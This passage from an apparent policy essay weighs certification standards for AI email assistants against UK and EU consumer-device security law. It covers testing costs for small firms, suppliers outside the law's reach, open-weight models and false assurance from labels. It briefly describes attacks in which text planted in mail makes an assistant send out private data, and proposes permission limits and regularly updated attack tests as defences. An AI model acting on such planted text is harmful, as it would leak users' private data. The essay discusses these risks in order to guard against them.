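A test for an email assistant could be much shorter. Five experts could finish the sample standard's 200 hours of testing in one week, though repairs would take more time. If no tester were available, the company could launch with every outgoing route switched off, and users could still search and summarize their mail. Good design can reduce the delay, but people who need the full product would still have to wait, and so would the company to learn from real use.

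The burden on small firms is harder to estimate because there is little data on compliance costs. Before the device law took effect, the government surveyed manufacturers, but only 33 responded. According to DSIT's *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT*, 68 percent had taken legal advice and 52 percent had used an outside assessor, which the law didn't require. The survey summary doesn't include what they spent. Vague or unfamiliar rules probably cost small firms the most, since they have no lawyers of their own.

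A basic Cyber Essentials certificate costs a few hundred pounds, but only 0.2 percent of British private firms with fewer than ten staff have one, compared with 31 percent of large ones. The human part of the sample AI test would cost $40,000. A standard could lower that by exempting products that can't reach private data or can't send anything out. It could also let a startup reuse the results of a supplier whose permission software had already passed. ROCA shows the risk of relying too much on reused results, and the startup would still have to test how the parts work together.

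Even a fair test favors large companies because its cost doesn't depend on the number of users. A $40,000 human test costs less than half a cent per user for a product with 10 million users, but $20 per user for one with 2,000. Repeating it after each of three major updates would bring the smaller company's total to $80 per user. Public funding for a small firm's first test would help, at taxpayers' expense.

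New companies may also struggle with rules that cost almost nothing to follow, such as having a reporting policy. Only 24 percent of the 68 device makers that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025 had one, compared with 43 percent of the others. Given the low cost, many of the new firms may not have known or cared about having one. Free templates and clear guidance could help those that didn't know.

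Certification can also help a small firm compete, because a credible certificate gives buyers a reason to try an unknown company's product. In DSIT's evaluation, 69 percent of Cyber Essentials users believed the scheme had made them more competitive. That is only their opinion, but it fits Akerlof's account of markets where buyers can't judge quality.

### Suppliers that the rules don't reach

A national rule may burden companies at home while foreign ones ignore it. In *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, Which? reports that it checked 282 listings for smart doorbells and wireless cameras on Amazon, eBay and Temu in the first two days of the device law, and judged 88 percent of them to be in breach of the rule on update periods. Regulators also can't fine companies they can't find, and at Walmart in the United States, Panesar and colleagues found a GPS tracker with no brand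 name and another device whose supposed maker had a website that sold trousers.

The usual answer is to put duties on importers and shops too, as the device law does. App stores and companies that buy software could similarly refuse AI products without a valid test result. This would work fairly well for an assistant that needs access to a user's Gmail account, since Google could refuse the connection. It would work less well for a foreign chatbot on the web, unless a government was willing to block the site.

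Open-weight models are even harder to cover with a standard. A standard can apply to a company that builds a product on one, since the company controls the product's tools and permissions, but it can't stop a fraudster from running the same model at home. The objection holds for this kind of misuse, because even a rule requiring tests before publication would not bind a developer in a country without such a rule.

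### Old requirements and false assurance

Requirements can become outdated, as the password ban may have. Cyber Essentials addresses this with a yearly review of its controls. The FDA can revise its guidance without a new law, and did so in June 2025, according to 24x7's *FDA Finalizes Medical Device Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance*.

The same split would suit AI. The law could say that planted text must not make an assistant send out private data, and a technical body could update the attacks in the test every few months. Permission limits should need updating less often than attack tests, because locking the sending tool blocks an attack however it is worded. Frequent revisions are also a burden on companies, and large ones can keep up more easily.

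A weak technical standard can also undermine a good law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to accept reports of flaws. Panesar and colleagues complain that a draft of the supporting standard would let makers take these reports through an ordinary customer service address, which has worked badly for researchers in the past.

The last objection is that a certificate makes people feel safer than they are. A user who sees a security label on an email assistant may stop reading the approval screen. But many people already assume that somebody has checked what they buy. OPSS reports that in a survey of about 10,000 UK adults, 71 percent agreed that products sold in the country are generally safe because of regulations. Without a standard, that trust may be even less justified.

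Better labels can reduce false assurance. A certificate could name the version tested, the attacks it withstood and the certificate's expiry date, and the public could look up failed tests. For example, an assistant's certificate might cover its resistance to planted instructions but not the accuracy of its summaries. Most users will never read these details, so even a carefully written certificate will leave some false assurance.
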